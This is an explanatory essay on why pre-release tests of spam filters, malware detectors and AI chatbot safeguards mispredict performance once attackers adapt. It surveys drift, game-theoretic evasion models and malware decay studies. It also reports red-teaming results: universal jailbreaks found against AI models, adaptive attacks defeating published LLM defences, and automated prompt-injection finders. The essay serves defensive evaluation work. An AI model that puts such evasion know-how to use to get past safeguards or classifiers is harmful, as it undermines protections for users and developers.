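# Evaluating AI systems against adversaries who adapt after deployment

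## What a test before release measures, and what attackers then change

Spam filters, malware scanners, payment-fraud detectors and the safety measures on AI chatbots all have to work against attackers, meaning people who try to make a system fail for their own benefit. Developers test these systems before release, usually against known attacks, and score them by the percentage of attacks they stop. After release, attackers can study the finished system, try different attacks and keep the ones that work. How well the score predicts the system's performance after release depends on what the test measured and what has changed since.

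Most of these systems are or contain a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes such as harmful and harmless. Classifiers are one kind of safeguard for AI models. A safeguard is any measure against misuse, including training a model to refuse and watching accounts for suspicious activity.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), which ranks AI models by the strength of their safeguards, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of such requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the system against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the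 user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

Red teaming means attacking a system, with authorisation, to find its failures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024, AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, announced that it would sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than those that existed at the time.

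### How testers score a detector

A detector can miss harmful inputs or stop harmless ones, so evaluating it takes two measurements. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it blocks or flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks or flags. Most classifiers give each input a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The detection rate means little on its own, because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect one. Engineers often plot one rate against the other across all thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists this plot as the receiver operating characteristic.

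How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common attacks are. If 10% of apps are malware, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate will be right about 92% of the apps it flags. If only one app in a thousand is malware, that figure drops to about 9%. The share of malware in the test set therefore matters a good deal. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware detectors, collected estimates that between 6% and 18.8% of Android apps are malware. One well-known detector had earned its best published score on data that was 86% malware.

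The usual measure for AI safeguards is the attack success rate. It can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attack goals (each harmful request on a list, say) that the attacker reaches, perhaps after many attempts. If each attempt at a goal independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1% and K is 392, that chance is 98%.

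In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a paper's claim that one jailbreaking method was better than another because it reached 89% of its goals and the other reached 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each goal and the second had one, so the two figures measure different things, though both may be accurate.

The average success rate of single attempts isn't enough to work out the success rate over many attempts. If 20% of single attempts against a model succeed, it might be that a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, in which case fifty tries at each request still succeed on only 20% of them. Or every request might work one time in five, in which case fifty tries at each succeed on practically all of them.

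In large tests, another model usually judges whether each attempt succeeded. These judges make mistakes, and their error rates differ between systems. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be the judge's detection rate times α, plus its false positive rate times (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against each of two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is correct on about 80% of each system's outputs, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

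### When a score carries over

A test score is an estimate from a sample. Statistical methods can estimate how far the score is likely to be from the true value, provided that later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that standard test methods build it in. In cross-validation, for instance, the developer repeatedly splits one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Both parts come from the same dataset, so they resemble each other however much the inputs outside it change.

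Splitting malware samples at random into training and test data can overstate how well a detector will perform in real use. Malicious programs come in families of close variants, and a random split puts variants of the test samples into the training data. The detector then scores well on families that would have been new to it after deployment. Pendlebury and colleagues argue that only a split by date, with all the training data older than all the test data, imitates deployment.

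The share of attacks a filter catches can change greatly when only the mix of attacks changes. For example, a filter might catch 99% of type A attacks and 40% of type B attacks. If the test set is 95% type A and 5% type B, the filter catches 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 96%. If attackers shift after release until 80% of attacks are type B, it catches 0.20 × 99% + 0.80 × 40%, or about 52%. The share of attacks that get through rises about twelvefold, from 4% to 48%, even though the filter is as good at catching each type as it was in the test.

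A bigger test set would not have given any warning. With 1,000 test attacks, the sampling error on the 96% is roughly one percentage point either way. A million attacks would make that error negligible, but the figure would still stop applying once the mix of attacks changed. Separate scores for each type would have helped, because the 99% and the 40% can be used to calculate the result for any mix of the two. But only 50 of the 1,000 attacks are type B, the type that comes to matter most, so the 40% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Separate scores also can't cover a type C that nobody had thought of when the developer put the test set together. Vassilev and colleagues require a defence to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones.

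### Four kinds of change after release

The shift from A to B could have come about in several ways, and only some of them are responses to the filter.

Concept drift is any change over time in the data a model sees that makes its training data less representative. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, defines it as a change in the joint probability P(X, y) of inputs X and their true labels y. That probability is the product of P(X), how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|X), which label that kind of input should have. Some researchers call a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift, because the correct boundary between harmful and harmless inputs does not move. In the example, type B attacks were always harmful and only their frequency changed, so the drift is virtual, but it still nearly halves the detection rate.

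By that definition, everything attackers do to the inputs counts as drift too. *Ordinary* concept drift is the change that would have happened even without the system. People write about different things in their emails, honest app developers adopt new tools, and spammers find new products to sell. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on detecting drift in security data, distinguishes adversarial drift from this natural kind. Biggio and colleagues do the same in their mathematics by marking each sample according to whether an attacker has manipulated it.

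Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a detector passes it. Attackers respond to the system by aiming their changes at its weaknesses, whereas ordinary drift happens without regard to those weaknesses, so some of it does no damage. A sender whose type A messages keep getting blocked has a reason to rewrite them as type B, and the better the filter is at catching type A, the stronger that reason is. Years of watching ordinary drift therefore give a developer little basis for predicting how fast evasion will happen. The next section covers how attackers find weaknesses and how theorists model their choices.

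Some attackers respond by moving from a defended target or channel to a weaker one, which is called displacement. FAR.AI expects this among people who misuse AI, because someone whom one model refuses will probably try several others. Displacement can make a filter look worse even as its users become safer. Suppose the filter from the example faces 1,000 attacks in the proportions of the test set, 950 of type A and 50 of type B, and about 40 get through. Nine in ten of the type A attackers then go elsewhere. The detection rate falls from 96% to 79% because the remaining attacks are harder to detect on average, yet only about 31 now get through. These figures don't include the departed attackers' effect on their next target, whose developer sees a wave of attacks unrelated to any change it made.

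The last kind of change is the arrival of new or better equipped attackers. This alters the threat model, which describes who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Reports of successful attacks may draw new attackers to a particular system, but attackers' tools mostly improve for reasons unrelated to that system. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another. The share of harmful requests on which an attacking model succeeded, averaged over a fixed set of targets, rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets also tended to resist better, but a system already in use does not grow more capable as attackers' tools improve. They conclude that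 each newly released model raises the risk to models already deployed, though heavy safety training can delay this.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, it succeeded far more often than the human red teamers had, and it found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Those models had not changed since their release, so an outsider with a comparable tool would have posed a threat that tests with human attackers had not measured.

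These changes look alike in a company's logs, which record a falling detection rate but not its cause, yet they call for different remedies. For ordinary drift, Biggio and colleagues recommend evaluating how quickly a classifier recovers after the data change. For attackers who respond, they want the developer to work out the likely attacks beforehand and simulate them. This is why it matters whether a test is static or adaptive. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the system under test, so it does not measure evasion. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or adjusts against the particular defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models, most of which had first reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

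### Three things a test might predict

When people say that a test "predicts" later performance, they may mean the later failure rate, the ranking of competing systems, or the time until the first serious failure.

An ordinary test can greatly understate how often a system fails under attack. Biggio and colleagues examined a system that checks identity by face and fingerprint together. At a setting a cautious operator might choose, the chance of accepting an impostor was 0.001 in the ordinary test. It rose to 0.10 for an impostor with a perfect copy of the user's face, and to about 0.70 for one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The researchers simulated these copies and acknowledge that assuming perfect ones may be too pessimistic. But these rates are at least 100 times the ordinary test's, so imperfect copies could still succeed far more often than that test suggested.

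A test can be wrong about every system's failure rate and still rank the systems correctly, but the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the filter from the example has a competitor that catches 90% of type A attacks and 80% of type B. On the test set, the competitor catches just under 90% of all attacks, and the original filter catches 96%. After the shift, the competitor catches 82% and the original filter 52%. The order flips once type B makes up more than about 18% of attacks. Biggio and colleagues saw something close to this in spam filtering. Eight filters performed very similarly in an ordinary test, so a developer could have picked any of them. Under a simulated attack that altered more and more words in each message, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter stayed ahead throughout.

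Time to the first serious failure matters most where a single successful attack does lasting harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two AI systems released six months apart. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The jailbreaks worked about equally well, but one took 10 minutes to find and the other more than 7 hours. A success rate measured with the finished jailbreaks would have made the two systems look about equally weak. AISI had by then broken every system it had tested, so it could still distinguish systems by how long its experts took to break them, but not by whether they succeeded.

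FAR.AI measures much the same thing in dollars. Its automated toolkit found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures apply only to attackers using that toolkit, and skilled people would do better. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the dollar figures, at least between the top and the bottom of the table. Neither hours nor dollars measure harm. AISI notes that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Compliance therefore does not measure uplift, the extra ability to do harm that the system gives an attacker beyond what other tools provide.

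Even with a good estimate of the failure rate, a developer cannot predict when a safeguard will first fail without knowing how many attempts will come and whether attackers learn from the ones that fail. A test before release measures neither. If each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is about 25 for the filter at its test score and about two after the shift. If a service receives a million attempts a day, a safeguard that lets through one in 100,000 will let through about ten on the first day. Testing can still delay a successful attack and increase the effort it takes. Vassilev and colleagues accept that no amount of testing will find every attack, but they defend testing because it can close off many routes and so push the effort required beyond what would-be attackers are able or willing to spend.

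## How attackers learn from a deployed system

An attacker can often get past a system without knowing how it works, by trying something, seeing what happens and changing what failed. Stein (2011), a Facebook engineer, presented this process in a workshop talk as a loop of four phases: attack, detect, defence and mutate. *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains the phases. During the attack phase, the defender has noticed nothing and little hinders the attacker. During detect, the defender knows about the attack but is still working out a response. The defence phase starts when the response makes the attack useless and ends when the attacker finds out. In the mutate phase, the attacker looks for a way round the response, and the loop starts again. The attacker has control during attack and detect, and the defender has control during defence and mutate. The defender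 therefore benefits from noticing attacks early and from the attacker being slow to notice the response.

### From a failed attempt to a working attack

Attackers depend on feedback, and some kinds are much better than others. Spammers can open accounts with an email provider, send messages to themselves and see which ones arrive. Someone misusing a chatbot sees the answer within seconds. When a platform closes an account, the owner learns that something went wrong but not which action caused it. Money arrives slowly but is very informative, because it shows that the whole scheme worked and not only that a message got past a filter. According to the website 150sec, early spammers' emails vanished without any reliable sign of which tactics were working.

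Feedback lets an attacker infer roughly which inputs will pass. If two attempts differ in one respect and only one passes, the attacker learns that the difference matters. Developers can keep a classifier secret, but *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

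The attacker then alters the attack and tries again. Some alterations take almost no effort, while others defeat the attack's purpose. Hardt and colleagues point out that spammers can easily make a message longer, but lose revenue if they remove the link the message was meant to deliver.

An attacker who finds a version that works can reuse it, pass it on or sell it. In *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, a report from the security company Cofense, Gannon (2025) found that many methods of avoiding detection come built into the kits that phishers buy, so the buyers don't have to discover those methods themselves.

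### Practising on a copy

Every attempt on the real system uses resources and may alert the defender, so attackers have a reason to practise elsewhere. They can use another product of the same kind or train a copy to imitate the target's decisions. An attack transfers if it also works on a system its maker did not practise on.

Attacks often transfer between systems that do the same job because those systems learn similar patterns from similar data. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this indirectly. The researchers trained spam filters on mail sent to a linguistics mailing list and tested them on a different collection, whose legitimate messages concerned conferences and jobs. The filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on that second collection. Apparently the two sets of mail contained much the same signs of spam, so an attacker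 with some other set could probably build a useful stand-in for the deployed filter.

The copy doesn't have to be exact. It will overstate the effect of some changes and understate the effect of others, but an attack that passes the copy by a wide margin has a good chance of passing the target too. However, the changes that look best on the copy tend to be the ones whose effect it overstates, so the attacker may need a few more changes to pass the target.

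An attacker's copy of a classifier can't imitate decisions the attacker never sees, and it won't reveal that the company also watches accounts for suspicious activity. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) concludes that a copy makes it matter far less whether an attacker has full knowledge of the system or none, but these limits make that too strong as a general rule.

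### The attacker's value and cost

Most formal models of this process give the attacker some version of the same rule. Let x be the original input, x′ an altered version, V the value of getting through and c(x, x′) the cost of the alteration. The attacker picks the x′ that maximises

V × P(x′ passes) − c(x, x′).

If the attacker knows the system exactly, the probability that a given version passes is always 0 or 1. The attacker then finds the cheapest version that passes and uses it if it costs less than V.

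Suppose an attack is worth 10 and needs five changes to pass. If each change costs 0.2, all five cost 1, leaving a profit of 9, so the attacker adapts. If each costs 2.5, the total is 12.5 and the attacker gives up. The break-even point is 2 per change. These costs include any value the attack loses because of the changes, such as sales lost because the message is less persuasive.

Uncertainty lowers the break-even point. An attacker who thinks the five changes have only a 50% chance of working expects to gain 5, and will pay at most 1 per change. A second target also lowers it. If the changes are certain to work but the attacker could make a profit of 6 elsewhere, adapting to this system is the better choice only if each change costs less than 0.8.

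### Three models of filters and attackers

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an attacker. They assumed that the attacker knows everything about the filter, including how strongly each word counts as a sign of spam, and that the filter's developer knows the attacker's costs and gains. They admitted that neither side is likely to know this much in practice, though each can usually make a rough guess.

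In the basic version, each side moves once. The attacker finds the alteration with the lowest penalty that gets each spam message past an ordinary filter, and the developer then builds a new filter that accounts for these alterations. For each harmless-looking message, the new filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the attacker would have turned into it. In one simulation, the attacker gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost 1 point for each word replaced with a synonym. The ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attacker adapted and 408 afterwards, while the new filter missed 164. Anticipating the attacker can therefore help a developer considerably if they predict the attacker's method correctly, but that prediction is difficult.

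When the researchers let the game continue in a version where the attacker added harmless words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. In each round, the attacker trained a copy on the current filter's decisions and attacked the copy, which performed about as well as the real filter. Words that had made spam look harmless became signs of spam once the developer retrained the filter. The attacker then dropped them, and the next retraining made them look harmless again.

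In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their attacker starts with one message that passes and one that doesn't, can submit others, and learns only whether each one passes. They asked how many queries the attacker needs to find a passing message that is nearly as good for the attacker as the best one. For linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, the number grows only polynomially with the number of features, even when it is computationally hard to work out which features matter. The attacker needs only one such message and can leave most of the filter's decision boundary unexplored. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader class of classifiers.

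Lowd and Meek also simulated this with filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one common type of filter, the median run took about 261,000 queries when the attacker chose words from a dictionary of 23,000, and about 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words. In over half the runs, the resulting message was within 17% of the best possible one for the attacker. These figures exclude runs that failed at the start (16% against one type of filter and 28% against another). Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected attackers with domain knowledge to need far fewer queries. Sending 25,000 queries takes about seven hours at one test message per second, but 250 days if the provider limits the attacker to 100 a day.

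Email providers have to release a filter before spammers can respond to it. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before choosing. The developer therefore picks the filter that will do best after the senders have made their best response. The two sides' aims conflict but are not exact opposites, since a fraudster wants profit rather than as many filter errors as possible. A developer who prepares for an attacker trying to maximize errors will often be too pessimistic.

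Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of old mail and tested them on real mail from later months and years. Their best Stackelberg filter, which assumes the attacker sees the filter before responding, significantly beat a standard filter in 69 comparisons and lost in 6. There was little to gain on a collection covering only about three months. A filter that assumes both sides move at once did almost as well as the Stackelberg filter, winning 14 comparisons against it and losing 16. These results favour preparing for attackers' responses, but are little evidence of how much attackers know about the filter. They also don't separate those responses from ordinary drift in the mail.

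When the researchers multiplied the model's penalty for alterations by 256, the predicted number of words a spammer adds or removes per message fell from about 32 to under 2.

### Models in which people respond to a published rule

People who aren't attackers also adapt to classifiers. Hardt and colleagues begin with a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, which gives parents a reason to buy books even if nobody reads them. In their model, the designer publishes the classifier, and each person then decides whether to change their own data. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a person gains 2 by moving from rejection to acceptance and will change their data only if doing so costs less than 2.

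*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a test whose right pass mark is 50 when nobody games it. If people can raise their scores by up to two points, a pass mark of 52 restores perfect accuracy, because everyone who deserves to pass can still reach it and nobody else can. Raising the threshold works badly for spam filters, since most honest senders don't adjust their messages to suit them, so a stricter one would block more honest mail.

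Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier for certain simple cost functions, such as one where going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that it is hard to find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve.

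They also tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for spammers to change each of 15 features, rating it ten times as hard to remove a link as to add a word. Their classifier beat a standard one even with little gaming and partly wrong estimates. But they simulated the gaming with the same kind of rule they used to design the classifier.

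Standard models of strategic classification assume that people know the classifier exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and studies people who have to estimate an unpublished classifier from data, which is closer to the position of most attackers.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalised the problem to any model whose use changes the data it will meet. Attackers are one cause of this. Another is a bank that charges risky borrowers more and so makes them likelier to default. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that turn up once the model is in use, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

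PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The coin has its own bias μ, and the forecast adds to it with strength ε. The stable setting is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), and the forecast for one side is 50% plus the setting. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable forecast is about 77%, which matches the true chance. The optimal forecast is 90%, which raises the true chance to 80%. That forecast is ten points too high, but it makes the coin easier to predict,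 and the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170.

Suppose attackers can use method A, which does 5 units of harm each time it gets through a filter, or method B, which does 3, and the filter can block only one of them. If it blocks A, attackers use B. If the company then retrains the filter on the new attacks, it blocks B, and attackers go back to A. With repeated retraining, the harm from each successful attack alternates between 3 and 5. The best choice is to block A permanently and accept 3, although the company's logs would then show the filter missing every current attack.

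Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and sufficiently curved, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. The stable model is then also close to the optimal one. In their simulation of loan applicants who alter their data, retraining settled within a few rounds when the data was hard to alter and failed to settle when it was easy.

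Attackers may not meet these conditions. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions instead of modelling what people want. The attacker in the earlier example does not respond smoothly, making five changes at a price of 1.99 each but none at 2.01. Perdomo and colleagues also require that deploying the same model at different times produces the same data, which rules out attackers who learn more about an unchanged system over time.

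### How real attackers differ from the models

Real attackers rarely have the knowledge that most of these models give them. Many attacks in research papers use gradients, which are calculated from a model's internal workings and show how small changes to an input would affect its output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) drew on case studies from large companies. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't normally query systems that detect network intrusions, and describes simple changes made blind as the most practical attack on them.

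An attacker without access to a system's gradients can still use trial and error, so withholding them does not make the system safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that such an attacker could search in much the same way as a researcher, making random changes and keeping the best.

Evidence about real attacks is thin. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases described as "real-world" and found that academics had staged some of them without malice, while others would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. Criminals whose attacks succeed have little reason to publish them. Much of the evidence also predates automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, which can search for attacks on behalf of people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

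Attackers also differ from one another. Brückner and Scheffer combine all senders into a single player, but some people send crude spam while others run a business. In *Facebook Immune System*, Stein, Chen and Mangla describe well-funded attackers with full-time skilled staff and networks of hijacked computers. Suppose that attackers' costs in the earlier example are spread evenly between 0 and 4 per change. Half of the attackers have costs below the break-even point of 2, so they adapt. If the developer makes every change 0.5 more expensive, the share that adapts falls to 37.5%. The combined response is gradual even though each attacker's decision is all or nothing, so smoothness may be a reasonable assumption for a large and varied group. The assumption fails when someone sells a tool that lowers everyone's costs at once.

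Most attackers have several targets, whereas each of these models has one and so leaves out displacement.

### What sets the speed of adaptation

The models mostly describe the behavior attackers settle into, not how long they take to reach it. Lowd and Meek come closest to measuring time, because they count queries. A rough estimate of the time requires four more quantities: how long feedback takes, what each attempt costs, how much a success is worth, and how many attackers share what they learn.

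If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to find a version that works and makes them one at a time, the search takes about 17 hours when feedback takes a minute and nearly three years when it takes a day. Running 100 accounts at once cuts the three years to ten days, or somewhat more, because simultaneous attempts can't build on one another. Slow feedback therefore protects a system only if the defender also makes accounts hard to get. Changing the system during the search may invalidate some of what the attacker has learned, but Lowd and Meek left open how much.

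The search is worth starting only if the attacker can earn back its cost before the defender blocks the attack. If each attempt costs 0.5, the search costs 500. At a profit of 9 per use, as in the earlier example, the attacker has to use the finished attack 56 times to break even, and so loses money if the defender reliably blocks new attacks within 40 uses. If the attack is worth 20 per use instead of 10, the profit is 19 and the attacker breaks even after 27 uses, so the same defender is too slow.

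Sharing changes the calculation more than any of these. If ten attackers split the cost of the search, each pays 50 and breaks even after six uses, and only one of them needs the skill to carry it out. An attacker who succeeds alone adds a few failures to the total the developer sees, but if that attacker sells the method, every buyer can adapt on the same day, and a failure rate that has been steady for months may rise suddenly.

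## Malware detectors and the loss of accuracy over time

Malware is unusually well suited to checking a test score against what happened later. AndroZoo, an archive of more than 22 million Android apps, records roughly when each app appeared. A researcher can train a detector only on apps from 2014, then measure how much of the malware from 2015, 2016 and later years it catches.

### How a detector learns from old malware

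To build a learned detector, a developer collects programs, labels each one as malicious or harmless, and trains a classifier on them. The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury et al.) counted an app as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded apps flagged by one to three.

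The developer also has to turn each program into data. DREBIN, an Android detector from 2014 that many researchers still use as a baseline, examines an app without running it. It lists the permissions the app requests, the system functions it calls and the network addresses it contains. Every item in the training data becomes a feature, with the value 1 if an app has it and 0 if not. The learning algorithm gives each feature a weight, and the detector flags an app if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold.

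Those weights describe the malware of the training period. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) traced most of DREBIN's later decline to about 100 features. Some had indicated a harmless app until malware began to have them too, and others had indicated malware but then went out of use.

A random split, such as the one in cross-validation, hides this decline. The detector may be trained on a 2016 variant and then tested on a 2015 member of the same family. Its training data also contains examples of nearly every family in the test set, including those that did not exist at the start of the period.

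Dates can also leak if the harmless apps and the malware come from different years. If all the harmless apps in a collection are newer than the malware, a detector can separate the two groups very well by checking whether an app uses a system function that Android introduced recently, but it has then only learned to tell new apps from old ones.

### What a time-ordered test found

Pendlebury and colleagues gathered 129,728 apps from January 2014 to December 2016, including 12,735 malware apps. They kept the share of malware near 10% each month, trained on the 2014 apps, and tested on those from 2015 and 2016.

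Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector catches 50 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless apps, its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is about 0.63.

DREBIN's F1 was 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 in the time-ordered test. The F1 of MaMaDroid, which models the sequence in which an app calls system functions, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware made up 10% of the apps in both tests, so a change in that proportion can't explain the drops. Cross-validation gave the detectors more training data (nine tenths of three years' apps instead of one year's), which may account for some of the difference.

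Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged 274. A company that tracked only user complaints about blocked apps would have missed most of these errors.

Unrealistic proportions of malware can hide the decline completely. When malware made up 90% of the apps in both training and testing, the time-ordered scores were 0.94 and 0.96. But a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test.

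To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced AUT, the area under the curve of performance over time. If f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are a detector's scores in N successive months, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_{k+1})]/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

AUT is the average height of the curve. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6. A detector that scores 0.6 in all four months has the same AUT, but anyone choosing a detector for the fifth month would much prefer the steady one.

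Over 24 months, AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. MaMaDroid scored lowest even though its published score, up to 0.99, was the highest of the three. The network and DREBIN had scored about equally well in cross-validation on the same apps. In this case, cross-validation, the usual test, was misleading about both the failure rates and the ranking.

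The 2024 extended version shows that even a two-year test may be too short to rank detectors. Pendlebury and colleagues enlarged the collection to 259,230 apps and tested on four years, 2015 to 2018. DREBIN's AUT by year was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, and the network's was 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37. The network's earlier lead had disappeared, and over the full 48 months the two were nearly level at 0.50 and 0.49. The decline was also uneven. DREBIN recovered to 0.55 in one quarter near the end and scored 0.14 in the next.

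The same researchers found less decline outside Android. A detector for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had 0.97, though over only ten weeks. The researchers suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android. Identifying which family a malicious Windows program belongs to is a harder task. *A Comprehensive Study on Learning-Based PE Malware Family Classification Methods* (2021) found that no method scored above 45% F1 on this task when tested on later industrial data.

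### Longer records

Two newer collections extend the Android record to 2025. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and tests four common kinds of classifier trained on data from 2013 and 2014. The classifier that did best on data from those two years had an F1 score of 97% on it. Its average F1 fell to 59% for 2016 and 2017, and to 47% for 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2% at first to 64% in the last period, while its false positive rate stayed below 3% throughout.

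F1 depends on the proportion of malware in the test set. A detector that catches half of all malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps has an F1 of 0.66 if half the apps are malware and 0.53 if one in twenty is. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This shortage may have exaggerated the sharp drops in F1 that they report from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024. But the share of malware that the detector missed does not depend on this proportion, and its rise shows that most of the decline is real.

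Between those drops, from 2019 to 2022, the scores partly recovered without any retraining. A detector's age is therefore a poor guide to how well it performs. A developer who extrapolated from the decline up to 2018 would have predicted scores that were too low for the next four years, and doing the same with data up to 2022 would have given too high a prediction for 2024.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), from the same university group, has 858,859 apps and describes each one by its contents, its behaviour when run, and the structure of its code. Detectors based on contents generally held up best, even though behaviour might seem the hardest of the three for malware to change. Combining the three helped somewhat. For one classifier trained on apps from 2013, F1 on apps from 2018 to 2025 was 36% with contents alone and 48% with the best combination.

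Newer Windows data again look more stable, at least over short periods. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) contains 3.2 million files of six types, most of them Windows programs. After training on 52 weeks of files, a standard classifier caught 94.5% of the malware from the next 12 weeks at a false positive rate of 1%. Joyce and colleagues conclude that such a classifier performs well despite several weeks of drift. A 12-week test gives little evidence about whether accuracy would decline slowly over a longer period, as it did on Android.

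### Drift or evasion?

Most decay curves do not identify their cause, any more than a company's logs do.

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes three ways a malware family changes. Malware writers fix faults and add functions, the compilers and libraries they use get updated, and they disguise the program to avoid detection. Only the disguise is evasion. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) adds that criminal groups follow fashions, so old families can become common again. That could explain a recovery like the one in LAMDA, though Haque and colleagues did not test this.

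Researchers disagree about which cause of drift matters most. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) argues that malware drifts because malware authors try to evade detection for profit. *TIF* (2025) found that natural drift alone was enough to disrupt existing methods, and left adversarial drift for later work. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers the two at least partly inseparable, because malware authors change their programs to evade detection and improve them at the same time.

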